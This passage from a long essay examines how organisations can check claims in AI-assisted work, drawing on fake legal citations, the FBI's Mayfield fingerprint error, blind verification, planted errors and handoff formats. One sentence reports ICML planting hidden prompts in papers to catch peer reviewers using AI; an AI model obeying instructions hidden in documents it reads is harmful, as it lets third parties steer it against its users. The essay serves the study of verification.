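Lawyers signed nearly all the filings described here, so a signature does not guarantee that anyone checked the sources. These cases can't show how often signing prompts a check, because when a lawyer checks before signing and removes a fake case, the court record doesn't show it.

General promises to be careful seem to do little. Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, had sworn in another federal case in June 2025 that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candour. The Fifth Circuit later concluded that she had taken no steps to verify her brief, and fined her $2,500. A signature can also be a formality. Out-of-state lawyers often work with a local lawyer who is admitted to the court, and in *Withers* the local lawyers had not reviewed the filings.

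Penalties may also focus too much on what lawyers do after an error is found. Elrod writes that Hersh would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 cases and finds that candour and delay often affect the outcome. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error once someone has found it, but less reason to look for errors beforehand, especially if they think nobody else will.

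Wilner's order to Lacey's lawyers had a much clearer effect. It named two people, one of whom had to check every citation within three days and swear to the result. They also knew that Wilner looked up citations, so they could expect the kind of individual feedback that had restored people's effort in the Berlin experiments. Leslie faced a comparable demand in *Payne* and found most of her remaining errors.

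Courts could create some of this expectation by looking up a few random citations in every brief. In Lacey's brief, where nine of the 27 citations were bad, two random lookups would find at least one bad citation 56% of the time, and five would find one 89% of the time. If only one of the 27 were bad, five lookups would find it just 19% of the time. Random lookups would therefore work better against careless filings with many bad citations than against a single invented case. Somebody would also have to do them, and a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI citation errors, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

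## Making the second check independent of the first

Most of the lawyers who filed invented cases had never looked them up. In 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners compared the evidence closely but still confirmed a colleague's mistake.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. The FBI's computer compared one of the prints with millions on file and listed 20 candidates. On 19 March, an examiner named Green concluded that the print belonged to one of the candidates, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match, and the head of the unit, Wieners, agreed.

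The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock but found nothing that linked him to the attacks, according to a 2006 review by the Justice Department's Inspector General. On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared his prints and reported a "negativo" result. Two days later, the FBI laboratory told investigators it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also attributed the print to him. That same day, the Spanish police said it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

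The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* traces the error partly to how the computer search works. The computer lists the stored prints that look most like the one from the scene. If the right person is not on file, these are the prints most likely to fool an examiner. One specialist told the office that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. It is hard to say how much riskier these searches are without knowing how many correct identifications also began with one.

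Mayfield's finger resembled Daoud's in as many as ten places, but Green had charted 15 matching features, and the other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. None of those five was among the seven features Green had marked on the blurred print before he ran the search. He seems to have found them in the blurred print only after seeing them in Mayfield's clear prints, which the office calls circular reasoning.

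Massey and Wieners both knew about the match before they looked. Several outside experts thought this had "tainted" their checks, and Wieners admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased him. But the Inspector General's office found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning. The office also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who did not work for the FBI, had reached the same conclusion.

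Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. He had no FBI colleagues to contradict, but he knew the FBI's identification when he reviewed it, so his check was primed too. A primed check can still succeed, since the Spanish examiners disagreed with the FBI even though they had probably seen its reasoning in the marked-up enlargements Green prepared for them in March. Because ten of the features really were similar, an examiner who knew nothing of Green's verdict might still have made Moses's mistake.

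### Hiding the first verdict

Forensic examiners call an independent check blind verification. FBI examiners asked for verification only when they had found a match, so a verifier could infer the first conclusion even if it was left off the file. Wieners, who had led the FBI unit since 2001, had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the examiners were nearly always right, or perhaps the verifiers seldom objected.

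The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an FBI team's proposal for one blind check per case. The verifier would receive the matching prints along with decoys, and in up to 10% of these packages nothing would match. The office objected that other matches in the same case would go through the ordinary procedure, so a verifier could tell which check was the test and relax for the rest. It preferred to scatter non-matches among all verifications and have someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that suitable decoys might be hard to find, because prints that nearly match are rare.

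The laboratory tried making decoys but found it too time-consuming, so it adopted a simpler rule. A second examiner would make a blind check whenever the first had reached a conclusion about only one print, whether that was a match, a non-match or no decision. A supervisor would choose someone from another team and give them an unmarked photograph. Because non-matches were also checked, the second examiner could no longer infer the first examiner's conclusion from the request. An office could do the same by including some drafts the first reader has rejected among those it sends for a second check.

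A field study of firearms examiners, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second was blind to the first's conclusion. If 10% of ordinary reviews ended in disagreement, about 36% of blind ones would. Knowing the first conclusion therefore seems to pull the second examiner towards it. But a disagreement doesn't always mean the first examiner made an error, because the blind examiner may be the one who was wrong.

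After the Mayfield case, the FBI had examiners who did not know the original results repeat 16 identifications from digital images. Others later did the same for 174 identifications that each rested on a single print. The examiners confirmed all 190. This is reassuring, but an error rate as high as 1.6% could have produced the same result, and that rate would mean dozens of wrong matches across thousands of identifications.

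An organisation also has to decide what happens when a blind checker disagrees with the first checker. If the two talk it over, the senior one may win. Forensic Resources, summarising research on firearms examiners, reports that higher-status examiners strongly influence the outcome of such discussions. The Inspector General's office suggested giving disputed prints to a new examiner, who would start from the beginning. This takes longer, but it prevents one examiner from talking the other into agreement.

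### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The analyst in the heat pump case read "31%" before she had her own figure. She could have looked up the growth rate first and then compared it with the draft. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a related idea by reanalysing ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

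In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Berger and colleagues simulated an alternative in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie if they disagree. For the simulation, they combined answers that people in ten datasets had given without AI advice. The alternative was more accurate than the usual arrangement in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

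Simple arithmetic shows where the gain comes from. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the machine is right, the final answer is right if either person is:

1 − (1 − h)²

When the machine is wrong, both people have to be right:

h²

If h is 70%, these come to 91% and 49%. With a machine that is right 77% of the time, the average in the ten datasets, the final answer is right about 81% of the time, which is better than the machine or either person alone. But when the machine is wrong, the final answer is right only 49% of the time, while one person working without the machine would be right 70% of the time.

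The real decisions followed the same pattern. Using tie-breakers was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who disagreed with the advice they received usually kept their own answer, adopting 34% of the correct advice and resisting 80% of the incorrect advice. Tie-breakers chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right and rejected it 47% of the time when it was wrong.

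So the arrangement produces more correct decisions but lets more of the machine's errors through, which makes it a poor model for verification. Where a source exists, it is better to open it whenever the two answers differ. If the analyst had noted 18% and the draft had 31%, she would have needed to check the release rather than get a third opinion. Doctors looking at a photograph of a mole have no source to check, so a vote makes more sense there.

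The study is also weaker evidence about the effect of order than it might seem. In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people in the advice group gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Any advantage over that group must have come from adding a second person and taking the final decision away from the first. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and when that person was a weak tie-breaker, results were worse than with advice.

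*Judge first, then ask*, an online lesson on working with AI, summarises an experiment by Agudo and colleagues that tested whether it matters if people make a judgement before or after seeing an AI's advice. The experiment involved 150 people and a simulated AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had committed to a judgement first were nearly twice as likely to be right as those who saw the advice first. When the AI was right, the advice-first group did better. Judging first is still usually better for a checker whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because checking a needless doubt against the source takes a few minutes.

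Judging first is harder with a four-page draft than with a yes-or-no question. An analyst can't predict every sentence, but she can look up the two or three most important figures before opening the draft. The Inspector General's office recommended something similar for fingerprints. Examiners would record what they saw in the blurred print before studying a candidate's, and would give less weight to any feature they noticed only afterwards. To save time on computer searches, they could first glance at the candidates and make the full record only if one looked promising. Under this rule, Green's five imaginary features would have stood out as late additions.

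### Telling each checker what they missed

Hiding the first verdict doesn't give the second checker a reason to work hard. In the Berlin plant experiments, people checked as well in pairs as alone once they expected individual feedback. To give that feedback, an organisation has to assign each check to one person, have that person record what they compared, get somebody to repeat a sample of the checks, and tell the original checker the result.

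Recording the comparison can help even before any feedback arrives. FBI verifiers used to document their work only with a signature. The Inspector General's office thought that if Green and Massey had been required to write down each difference between the prints, they might have noticed how many they were explaining away. It also warned that with this requirement the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases. If a manager adds such a rule without adding time, verifiers may just spend less time checking so they can fill in the longer forms.

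Ordinary work produces too few errors to give checkers much feedback. Suppose someone checks 200 briefings a year, 5% of them contain an error, and a colleague re-examines one in ten. A careful checker who misses 30% of errors lets three through, and a careless one who misses 60% lets six through. The colleague would find an average of 0.3 missed errors a year for the careful checker and 0.6 for the careless one, so it would take many years to tell them apart.

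### Errors planted on purpose

An organisation can get better data by planting errors. Airports do this with software that occasionally adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. With 20 planted errors in a year, the careful checker would find about 14 and the careless one about 8.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones escape. If a checker finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is about 70%. If she finds seven real errors over the same period, there were probably about ten, and she missed three. With 20 planted errors the estimate is loose, because her true detection rate could be from about 48% to 85%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A checker can catch a misspelt company name just by reading the page, but she has to open the release to catch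 a plausible growth rate that differs from it.

Forensic laboratories have used the same method with realistic cases. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a study of one fingerprint unit's records on 376 prints, which arrived in 144 test cases over two and a half years. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report that Dutch police made up 21 cartridge comparisons and submitted them to the national forensic institute as real cases. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a Houston laboratory runs such tests in six disciplines to eventually calculate an error rate for each.

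Tests like these can show how people behave when they miss errors. *Judge first, then ask* describes an experiment in which 77 people worked with an AI assistant seeded with plausible errors. Those who accepted the errors tended to paste whole paragraphs in quick succession, while those who caught them pasted less and often edited what they had pasted. This is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that pasting less would make anyone a better checker.

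The main danger is that a planted error gets out, so someone has to keep a list and remove every one before release, including those the checker missed. Tests also lose their value once people can recognise them, as the Inspector General's office saw in the FBI's plan. If a firm punishes people over the results, its staff will have a reason to warn each other about the tests. A small firm may find it simpler to plant errors in copies of old briefings, although checkers would then know it was an exercise.

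### Two people under the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a double check for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

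EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. A country could then exempt its police, while a private company that lawfully used the same technology would still need two people. Police and border officers can detain somebody after a false match, so the exemption may remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

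The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers adopted amendments in June that postponed it, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The new date for systems in this category is 2 December 2027, which Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* confirms for law enforcement and border control. The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendments passed, Kennedys expected neither that date nor the content of the oversight rules to change.

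The word "separately" appears to rule out a single check that two people sign. But the Act does not require either person to be unaware of the other's conclusion, and both will normally know which identity the system proposed, since that is what they have to confirm. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications may be enough. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm" at different times, but not whether the second had seen the first one's answer or how carefully either checked.

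The FBI's handling of Mayfield would probably have met this standard, whether or not searching for a crime-scene print would count as remote identification. Green and Massey were both qualified, and each compared the prints himself. Two people who each wrongly accept 20% of lookalikes could satisfy the Act's wording and together accept anywhere from 4%, if their errors are unrelated, to 20%, if the second always follows the first.

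A police force could strengthen the check by sending the second person the original image and several candidates, without the system's ranking or the first person's choice, and by including some sets in which nobody matches. Both people could still misidentify a stranger who looks like the suspect, because they would see the same resemblance.

### What a blind checker doesn't know

Hiding the first checker's work can also hide useful information. If the analyst had admitted she had not checked the figures, a blind second reader would have missed the best clue to where the error was. Likewise, a nurse who asks for an optional double check may have a specific doubt that her colleague needs to hear.

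An organisation can avoid much of this loss by giving the second reader information in stages. She first gets the source and a neutral question, such as what growth in installations the release reports. After recording her answer, she sees the draft and the first reader's notes, and can follow up any doubts they mention. She can still change her answer, but the first one stays on record, so a later reviewer can see whether she changed it because of evidence or because of who disagreed with her.

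Like all these designs, staging takes time. In the nurse trial, an independent check added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The delay matters more when a patient is in pain or a suspect may flee than when a briefing is due next week. Staff also tend to shorten a procedure they find too slow, which leaves the organisation with a primed check that is recorded as independent.

### A trial in which people lowered the grade

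A reviewer may also make good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the participant's pay.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 on average and people with it scored 4.34. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The weakest models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7, so people clearly improved on their work. The best scored above six, but people using them still averaged only about 4.35. Better models made people faster but didn't raise their scores. Merali concludes that people were actively degrading the strongest models' work.

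That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The participants were doing a task with a chatbot at hand, not reviewing finished drafts. Some may have asked it for help with only one part, or never seen the model's complete answer, which scored a six. The grades also measured overall quality, so a fluent report with one invented growth rate could score well, and a reviewer who fixed the rate but left a clumsy sentence might not raise the grade. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether people catch false claims.

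It does give managers a reason not to assume that every human edit is an improvement. One safeguard is to separate checking from rewriting, so that a checker can flag any claim but must cite a source before changing it. This wouldn't stop reviewers from making the prose worse, but it would protect correct figures from being changed just because they seem surprising. Flagging a claim should take less work than correcting it, since having to supply corrections seemed to make people in the emissions experiment reluctant to object.

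### When one checker is better than two

Suppose a firm allots 12 minutes to checking each briefing. Under Lijo's formula, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, two people checking for six minutes each find exactly as many errors as one person checking for 12, provided their misses are unrelated. But each checker first has to get to know the document. If that takes two minutes, one person has ten minutes left and misses 14% of the errors, while two people have four minutes each and together miss 20%.

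A second person is more valuable if each checker has blind spots, meaning errors they would overlook however long they looked. In the same example, if each checker's blind spots cover about a fifth of the errors and are unrelated to the other's, one checker and two checkers both miss about 31% of the errors. With larger unrelated blind spots, two checkers miss fewer errors than one. If they have the same blind spots, perhaps because neither understands how the statistics office counts installations, one person with the full 12 minutes still misses fewer errors than two.

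One checker would have been enough for the growth rate in the heat pump briefing, because anyone who found the two totals could see that 31% was wrong. The analyst needed to know that the check was hers alone, that models sometimes invent figures, and that somebody might later test whether she had checked. A second reader would have been more useful for a question she was not equipped to answer, such as whether installations are a good measure of the market.

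The same reasoning applies to harder judgements. A fourth FBI examiner with the same two sets of prints would probably have added little to the agreement of the first three. The court's expert had much the same material and repeated their mistake. The FBI changed its mind only after it could compare the Madrid print with Daoud's.

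## Sending the evidence along with the claim

The FBI's verifiers could repeat Green's comparison because they had both prints in front of them. The department head in the heat pump case had two pages without references, so she would first have had to find out where the growth rate came from. If people send the evidence along with a claim, a later reader can repeat the check in a minute or two, and can also see whether anyone has already done it.

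### A record for one figure

Suppose the analyst had opened the statistics office's release, noticed the mistake and changed 31% to 18%. She could then have attached this record to the figure:

| Entry | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Heat pump installations rose 18% last year" |
| Where it came from | A language model's draft, which gave 31% |
| Source | Statistics office, annual release, first edition, page 12; copy saved with the briefing |
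| Comparison | The release gives 50,000 and 59,000; 59,000 ÷ 50,000 = 1.18 |
| Who and when | The analyst, 3 March, 10.40 |
| Not checked | Whether the office counts replacements as installations; the other figures in the briefing |
| Check again if | The office revises either total, or anyone changes the number, the period or the wording |

The two totals are the hardest entry to fake because the model's draft gave only the rate, so the analyst had to get them from somewhere else. They also give the team leader something he can check, which "I've been through it" did not. He can redo the division in seconds and knows which page to open if he doubts the totals.

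He can use the list of things she did not check to decide how best to spend his own time. For example, 18% may overstate how fast the market is growing if the office counts replacement heat pumps as new installations, and he may know the industry well enough to find out whether it does.

The last entry is there because claims change as people pass them on. In the clinic example, the 12% stayed the same through every relay while the statement around it grew to cover all nine clinics. A record attached only to the number would have made the press statement look checked. Programmers have the same problem when someone edits a program after it has passed a test. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) ties each verdict to the exact version tested, so a corrected version counts as new and has to pass again. An office can do something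 similar by copying the claim's full wording into the record. Anyone who sees different wording on a slide then knows that the check does not cover it.

The record also has to stay with the claim when someone edits the text. The team leader cut the references to save space, and he would probably have cut a seven-line table too. People who relayed the voice-message forecasts left out most of the reliability information even though they remembered it, so a firm should not rely on each person to copy the record. It could keep the records in a shared file and put a short link beside the figure. The link would carry over if someone pasted the figure into a slide, but not if they retyped it.

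### Claims that rest on unchecked claims

Keeping a record for every statement would take too long. For a four-page briefing with 60 factual statements, at three minutes per record, the analyst would need three hours. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, offer a way to choose which statements to record. Verification debt is the checking that someone still has to do before anyone can rely on a claim. In their account, an unchecked idea creates no debt as long as everybody treats it as provisional. The debt starts when somebody uses the idea to support another claim or a decision.

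Suppose the client's staff use the 31% figure to project the market five years ahead. At that rate, 59,000 installations a year grow to about 228,000, while at 18% they grow to about 135,000. The board then approves a factory sized for the larger market. If the analyst then discovers her mistake, correcting the briefing is not enough, because the projection and the factory plan also depend on the old figure.

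Celik and Al-Hashimi want research teams to keep a map of such dependencies. The map links questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and shows whether each item came from a person or an AI system, who must review it and when it was last reviewed. When someone corrects an item, everything that depends on it goes back for review. Before a major decision, which they call a decision gate, the team either checks the claims behind it or has an accountable person explicitly accept the remaining debt.

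The map can also show when agreement adds no evidence. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn about rings, in which claims support one another in a circle. In the Curveball case, arrows from two of the intelligence services that endorsed his reporting would have led back to the same man. But whoever drew the arrows would have needed to know where each service got its information, which intelligence services seldom share.

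Nobody has tested the framework yet. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing ordinary AI-assisted projects with projects that keep a map, and measuring how many serious errors people find in each group and how long it takes to maintain the map. Work that passes between organisations would be harder to map than a single research project. The consulting firm could tell its client about the correction, but it could not see which of the client's documents had used the 31% figure.

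### How a record becomes another signature

Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that the record of a check may hide that the check was superficial, and that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look authoritative. Their gate has a similar weakness. The department head could accept the remaining debt on twelve documents with one click each, and each click would be recorded as an accountable decision. It would be better to make her accept a specific gap, in words such as "I am releasing this although nobody has compared the growth rate with its source," so that even if she still signs, she knows what was left unchecked.

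Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from a gate, where a rejection stops the work. But the Michigan hospital's software locked the computer until a second nurse signed, which ensured a signature but not a check. If a firm blocks every briefing with an incomplete record, people will probably invent some entries to complete it. The firm therefore has to accept "not checked" as an entry for most claims and reserve the gate for the two or three figures that the client's decision depends on.

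The firm can test the records if it asks for a detail that appears in the source but not in the draft, such as the two totals. Suppose an analyst completes 200 records a year and invents the detail in one out of five. A colleague who reopens the source for one record in ten will find about four invented entries. In the earlier example of a checker with 200 briefings, re-examining the same share turned up less than one missed error a year. The firm would therefore learn much sooner whether someone was opening the sources than whether they were good at finding errors.

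Software could fill in much of the record. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a handoff summary that an AI tool drafts from the history of the work and the sender confirms and completes. It would cover who is accountable, what the AI contributed, who checked what, which questions remain open and what the recipient should do. This would save time, but the part about checking could easily go wrong. A model asked to document the 31% might enter totals of 45,000 and 59,000, which give a rise of 31%. The analyst could see that the figures are consistent and confirm the record without opening the release. It is safer to have ordinary software copy the relevant row from the saved document, or to have the analyst type the totals herself.

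A record of who did what also can't show whether anyone understands the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) proposes checkpoints where a named person must explain a judgement, endorse it, answer challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. The team leader could run a small checkpoint by asking the analyst what the office counts as an installation. An analyst who had read only the model's draft would struggle to answer. Checkpoints work less well against honest mistakes. Green had charted 15 features to support his mistaken fingerprint match and could have explained it in detail.

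### A fixed format for handing over patients

Hospitals have the best evidence on whether people will use a fixed format to hand over work and whether it reduces errors. I-PASS is a format for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points and can ask questions.

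*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the handoff format in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the format, and then collected data for six more months at the same time of year as the first period. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role-plays, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses looked for errors in medical records, orders and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

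| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Diagnostic errors also fell significantly, but the small drop in medication errors could be due to chance. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

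The study had no control group, and the nurses who searched for errors knew whether the programme had started. Unpreventable harm barely changed, as we would expect if the programme worked and the nurses were searching as hard as before. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all nine. The programme also combined so many measures that we cannot tell from the results how much the restatement contributed.

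*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project at 32 hospitals, half of them in internal medicine. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs after the hospitals adopted I-PASS. The figure comes from the doctors' survey answers, and a campaign promoting the method may have influenced them. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, though statisticians with no ties to it analysed the data.

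The project gives stronger evidence that people can learn to use the format. The share of observed written handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 10% to 74%. Good written contingency plans, which set out what to do if something changes, rose from 24% to 73%. These plans resemble the "check again if" entry in the analyst's record, so it may be realistic to ask for that entry. But the hospitals had 18 months of outside coaching and monthly reviews of their results, far more support than most offices give a new form.

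Better handoffs have not always led to less harm. Six children's intensive-care units in Argentina introduced a Spanish version of the handoff programme in random order in 2018 and 2019, so that units still waiting could serve as a comparison. Staff followed the format much more closely afterwards, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days. The data were compatible with anything from 26% less harm to 34% more, which narrowly excludes a 30% reduction like the one in North America. The reviewers knew which period each record came from, but this would more likely have made the programme look better than hidden a benefit.

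Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handoffs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, measured how well doctors followed the steps and found improvement in all of them.

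Supporters of I-PASS reply that intensive-care units were already careful, and that comparison units now use parts of the method because it is so well known. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, a hospital introducing I-PASS today should expect a smaller benefit than the 2014 figures suggest.

### What repeating a message back confirms

Suppose an evening doctor tells the night doctor that a patient gets 10 units of insulin at eight, and she hears 100. When she repeats "100 units at eight", he corrects her. But if he has taken 100 from a mistaken discharge summary, she repeats it accurately and he confirms it. Both may now feel surer of the dose, though neither has looked at the medication chart. If she had misheard his 100 as 10, the right dose, he would have corrected her to the wrong one.

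Restating compares what the receiver understood with what the giver meant to say, so it can confirm that a message arrived even when the message is false. Medication errors did not clearly fall in 2014, which fits this limit but doesn't prove it, since many medication errors have nothing to do with handoffs. The night doctor could add a source check by reading the dose from the medication chart before her colleague tells her what he thinks it is.

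Having the receiver restate a message could be more useful for conveying doubts than for conveying doses. If the team leader had had to repeat the analyst's message, he might have said, "So you've checked the figures?", and she would have had to answer. The receiver could also repeat which points remain unchecked, as a reminder at the moment when people usually forget them. The I-PASS studies did not measure whether restating preserves such warnings.

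### Confidence and sources in intelligence reports

Readers of a written report usually can't question its author, so the author has to include the sources and doubts in the report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued two directives on this in 2007, after the intelligence failure over Iraq, and revised them in 2015.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. It assigns percentage ranges to words of likelihood, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, but they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. An analyst might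 think an event 60% likely on the basis of excellent evidence or of one rumour, and a reader who sees only "60%" can't tell which.

Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reporting on which their main judgements depend, so that a reader with access can retrieve it. They also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as access or motives. The directives strongly encourage a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

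Under these rules, a good summary of the evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories would have shown that nearly all the reports came from one man whom nobody had vetted, rather than citing "multiple sensitive sources." A policymaker could then have asked why nobody had vetted him.

But analysts can describe only what they know. Defense HUMINT had not attached its fabrication notice to the discredited informant's report, so an analyst could have cited that report correctly and still described its source as reliable. The analysts who explained away the wall in the satellite images believed Curveball, and they would probably have written "high confidence". A citation helps a reader find a weak source, but somebody still has to investigate whether the source is reliable.

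A rule like Directive 206 might have done more in Birmingham, where the evidence was public. An officer who had to cite a record of the West Ham match would have searched for one and found nothing. An officer who cited "Microsoft Copilot, 5 September" would have been honest about where the claim came from, but the silver commander would still have needed a fixture list to check it.

### What an AI label leaves to the reader

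Labeling work as AI-assisted takes the sender much less effort than providing a citation. In the Microsoft survey, 118 respondents (11.9%) wanted colleagues to disclose that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. Fifty respondents (5.0%) thought that AI use needed no special disclosure, or that failing to use AI was the real lapse.

Choudhuri and colleagues report that more respondents, 187 (18.9%), described AI as shifting work to the people who receive its output. When senders skipped their own review, recipients had to verify claims, cut unnecessary length or redo the work. The survey question was open-ended and asked about good and bad practice, so the share who had experienced the problem could be much higher. One of the few respondents who objected to "please verify" notes felt that the sender was subcontracting the job to them.

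A label can still help by correcting the reader's idea of how often drafts are wrong. But in Lijo's model, a reader who would take too long to find an error has no reason to start checking, even if she knows the true rate. A label is therefore most useful to someone close to the source. In Lacey, the associate who looked up his own cases on Westlaw might also have looked up those in the outline if he had known that they came from AI tools.

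Senders also have reasons to leave the label off. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI to draft, summarise and translate but avoided discussing it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. Detecting AI use doesn't solve this. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to find peer reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. But Ye points out that detecting AI in a review reveals little about which judgements the reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could defend them.

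When the analyst writes "AI drafted this. I compared the growth rate with the release, but nobody has checked the other figures," she commits to a statement that the team leader can test. The analyst could, however, put "AI-generated, please verify" on every document without reading any of them.

### Checks that anyone can run again

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do nearly all the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts covering 372 groups of problems. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that the results were at different stages of verification and that some later had to be revised or withdrawn.

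A result is easiest to recheck if it comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can download the code and rerun the check without needing to know how careful the author was or how many colleagues approved the paper.

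The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove. Celik and Al-Hashimi stress that people have to make this comparison, and small differences are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a familiar formula may not mean what a reader expects. Still, the reader only has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, and can leave the checking of a long proof to the computer. If every reader assumes that someone else has compared the statements, a valid proof may be attached to the wrong claim.

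Most factual claims cannot have a proof of this kind, because they depend on what happened and not only on agreed definitions and rules. A computer can repeat the division of 59,000 by 50,000, but somebody had to count the heat pumps. Software can still often repeat part of the check.

| Claim | What software can repeat | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem has a proof | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
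| Installations rose 18% | The division, and a comparison of the totals with the release | Whether installations are a good measure of the market |
| A court used certain words | A search for those words in the decision | Whether the context changes their meaning |
| A decision supports an argument | A search for the decision in a database | What the court decided and whether it applies |
| An informant saw a laboratory | Very little | Whether he was there and why he is talking |

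When a person has to read the source, a link to the exact passage shortens the search. In Lijo's example, if links cut the time to find an error from five minutes to one, the total time for checks, repairs and missed errors falls from about 18 minutes per draft to about 6. Links are therefore worth adding if this takes the analyst less than 12 minutes per draft. The saving would be smaller for errors that people fail to recognise even with the source open, like those that broke the written rules in the emissions experiment.

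Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that attaching a paper to a claim doesn't show that the paper supports it until someone has read the paper and found the evidence. A model can link to a genuine passage that has nothing to do with its claim. Sources also change, so the analyst's record needs a saved copy of what she saw on 3 March and a link to the current release, where readers can check whether the office has revised it since.

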